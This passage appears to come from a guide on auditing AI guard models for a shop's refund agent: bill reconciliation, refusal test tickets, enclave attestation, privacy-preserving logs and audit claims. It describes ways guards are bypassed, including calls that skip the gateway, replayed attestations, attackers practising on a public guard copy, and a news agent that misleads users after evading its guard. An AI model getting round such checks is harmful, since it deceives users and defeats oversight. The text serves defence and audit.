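Urista (2026), in *Who Pays for the KV Cache?*, tested this comparison on synthetic bills for an imaginary organisation. The gateway's log accounted for $11,815 of the $16,393 billed, or 72.1%. The rest came from a research team that called the providers directly. Urista's software at first read only one page of each provider's billing data, which contained about a quarter of the spending. If the shop made that mistake, the bill would seem to list fewer calls than the gateway's log, and the calls that bypassed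 the gateway would go unnoticed.

Even equal totals don't prove that the records agree, because a bill can list one call twice and omit another. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol, TokenProv, that matches each call the provider accepted with exactly one receipt. The provider and the intermediary that forwards the call both sign a record of the handover, so either can later reveal a call missing from the bill. In the paper's tests, processing outside the model took 54 to 66 milliseconds per request. The protocol needs the provider's cooperation, which a small shop can't demand.

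A call can go through the gateway without the guard model checking it, so the operator should also count the guard's verdicts and compare them with the number of calls. If the operator rents the guard model, the bill provides an independent count. These comparisons don't cover calls an employee makes through a private account with another provider, so the network still has to block those calls.

### Test tickets that the guard must refuse

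The shop can also regularly send its assistant test tickets that the guard has to refuse. The tickets should use a test customer and a dummy order, so that a failure does no harm, but should otherwise look ordinary. The security team can keep a private list of the tickets' identifiers instead of labelling them visibly, because a developer could write a special case for a visible label.

If the guard skips 1.5% of requests at random, the chance that at least one of 200 test tickets bypasses it is 1 − 0.985²⁰⁰, or about 95%. But tickets sent through the help desk can't reveal a bypass in the nightly retry job, because they never pass through that job, so each route to a refund needs its own tests.

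The shop must also decide when a failed test should raise an alarm. *Springdrift* (2026) describes a system for long-running agents. On every request, the system probes the model behind its input check. It treats a model error as inconclusive and alerts the operator after three failed probes in a row. This works well when a guard is completely down, but it can miss intermittent failures. If probes failed at random 10% of the time, any given three in a row would all fail only 0.1% of the time, so the shop should also monitor the overall failure rate.

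### Proof-of-Guardrail, step by step

All of this evidence requires the bank to trust somebody's records. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for users to verify that a guard ran without trusting the company that operates it. The method uses an *enclave*, a protected hardware environment whose contents the machine's owner can't read or change.

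1. The developer places a public guard and a small surrounding program in the enclave. This program passes the agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs through the guard.
2. When the enclave starts, the hardware platform computes a hash of this code, called a *measurement*.
3. The developer then loads the private agent, including its system prompt. The agent is not part of the measurement and can stay secret.
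4. For each reply, the platform signs an attestation that contains the measurement and a hash of the question and the reply.
5. The user checks the signature, calculates the expected measurement from the public code, and compares both hashes.

The researchers simulated cheating by changing the guard's code in 10 attempts, the attestation in 100 and the reply in another 100. Verification correctly failed every time. They then measured the overhead on a rented Amazon server.

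| | Ordinary server | Enclave | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety check by Llama Guard 3 | 421 ms | 547 ms | 30% |
| Reply in the safety test | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38% |
| Fact check by Loki, a program that searches the web | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 28% |
| Reply in the fact-checking test | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 25% |
| Signing the attestation | None | 98 ms | |
| Server per hour | $0.0104 | $0.192 | 18.5 times the price |

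The price is higher mostly because the enclave needs enough memory to hold the guard's entire software environment. One server costs about $138 a month, which the shop could easily afford for its refunds.

### What the attestation leaves open

The attestation shows that the guard ran, but the guard's verdict may still be wrong. In the safety test, Llama Guard 3 flagged 54% of the unsafe examples, and 59% of the examples it flagged were unsafe. The other 46% of unsafe examples could have gone through with valid attestations. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising the system as proof of safety.

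Even the claim that the guard ran needs qualification. In the experiments, the guard model ran at an outside provider, not in the enclave. The measured code shows which service it was written to call, but users have to trust that service to run the right model. In the chat version, the attestation covers only the reply, not the question, so an operator could present an old reply and its attestation as the answer to a different question. If an operator also runs an unguarded agent, its replies come without an attestation.

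That last gap closes if the recipient rejects anything without a valid attestation. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to gateways. The client software sends a prompt only after verifying the code in the gateway's enclave. The trusted part adds about six milliseconds per request and has only 851 lines of code, partly because it forwards messages without judging them. The refund gate could similarly require an attestation from the guard before each payment.

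The guard's code has to be public so that users can calculate its measurement and see what it does. But an attacker can then run a private copy and practise against it without leaving any failed attempts in the shop's logs. The attacker may even be the operator. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users after its developer has found a way past the guard. They recommend that users insist on guards that researchers have tested widely. An auditor could instead inspect a secret guard and publish only its measurement, but users would have to trust the auditor.

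### Keeping the evidence without keeping every prompt

A complete log of prompts would contain customers' names, addresses and complaints, and any passwords they had pasted into a ticket. An operator does not need most of this to prove that the checks ran.

| Material | What the shop can store | What it loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identifier, time, verdict, guard and policy versions | Plain text | Nothing |
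| Order number and amount | Plain text, with restricted access | Some privacy |
| Ticket and reply | A keyed hash, and an encrypted copy for a limited time | After deletion, nobody can judge the verdict again |
| Passwords and access keys | A note that software removed one | The exact text that the guard read |

An ordinary hash doesn't hide short or predictable text. If order numbers have four digits, anyone can hash all 10,000 possibilities and look for a match. A *keyed hash* includes a secret in the calculation, so only someone with the secret can test guesses. If a customer disputes what a ticket said, the shop can show whether the customer's copy matches the stored hash.

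The hash chain should cover hashes of the tickets rather than the tickets themselves, so that deleting a ticket doesn't break the chain. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes an authorisation gateway that encrypts messages and tool arguments and can clear them at a person's request, but leaves the log entries in place so that the chain remains intact.

Guidance on how much to record varies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers capture inputs, tool arguments, outputs and the model's reasoning. Zhao proposes that the second record keep only the fields the audit needs. Those fields are enough to show that a check ran, but an investigator needs the text to learn how an attack worked. The shop could keep encrypted tickets for a few weeks, have an employee review a sample, and then delete the tickets. The log could keep the employee's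 judgements without the customers' words.

### What an outside auditor can establish

Before accepting a job, professional auditors ask whether they have suitable criteria and can obtain the evidence. Zhao applies this practice to agents. A shop's claim that "we check every refund" is too vague to audit, because it leaves out the policy, the period and the records. A better claim would be "Between 1 and 31 March, the refund gate approved every refund under version 7 of the policy before it was paid." The auditor and the shop would agree beforehand on what would disprove this claim, and the auditor would then compare the gate's log with the payment provider's list of refunds.

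If the gate's log is complete, one payment without an earlier approval disproves the claim that every payment was approved first. Confirming the claim is harder, because the auditor needs a complete list of payments and an earlier approval for each. If the shop lost an hour of the gate's log, Zhao would leave the claim undecided for the payments in that hour and report the lost log as a separate failure.

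The auditor also has to consider who wrote the approvals, because the shop could add missing ones later. If the shop regularly deposited the log's latest hash with an outside party, the auditor can confirm that an approval existed before the payment. The hash doesn't prove that the gate made its four comparisons, so for that the auditor needs an attestation or has to trust whoever runs the gate.

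| Material | What the auditor can establish | What remains unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Configuration | Which checks the shop had set up on the day of the inspection | Whether they ran on a given request |
| The shop's logs | That nobody has changed the entries since the last outside deposit | Entries that were false or missing from the start |
| Providers' records | Payments without approvals, and model calls that skipped the gateway | Harm that leaves no outside record, such as bad advice |
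| Attestations | That known code processed a particular reply | Replies without attestations, and the quality of the guard |
| The auditor's own tests | Whether the checks refuse these cases today | Other cases, routes and versions |

The law adds little detail so far. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. This requirement takes effect in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Zhao notes that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. It may not apply to the shop, since a system counts as high-risk only for certain uses and products.

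The hardest claim to audit is that the verdicts were right. If 100 requests per million are attacks, a random sample of 300 would usually contain none, since the expected number is 0.03. Reviewing a sample of alarms can show how many were false, but not which attacks the guard missed. The auditor therefore has to send test attacks, and the detection rate applies only to attacks of that kind and to the version tested. *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates* (2026) argues that evidence about a model-based check counts only for a stated claim, configuration and period. So if the shop replaces the guard model in April, the March results no longer show how well its guard works.
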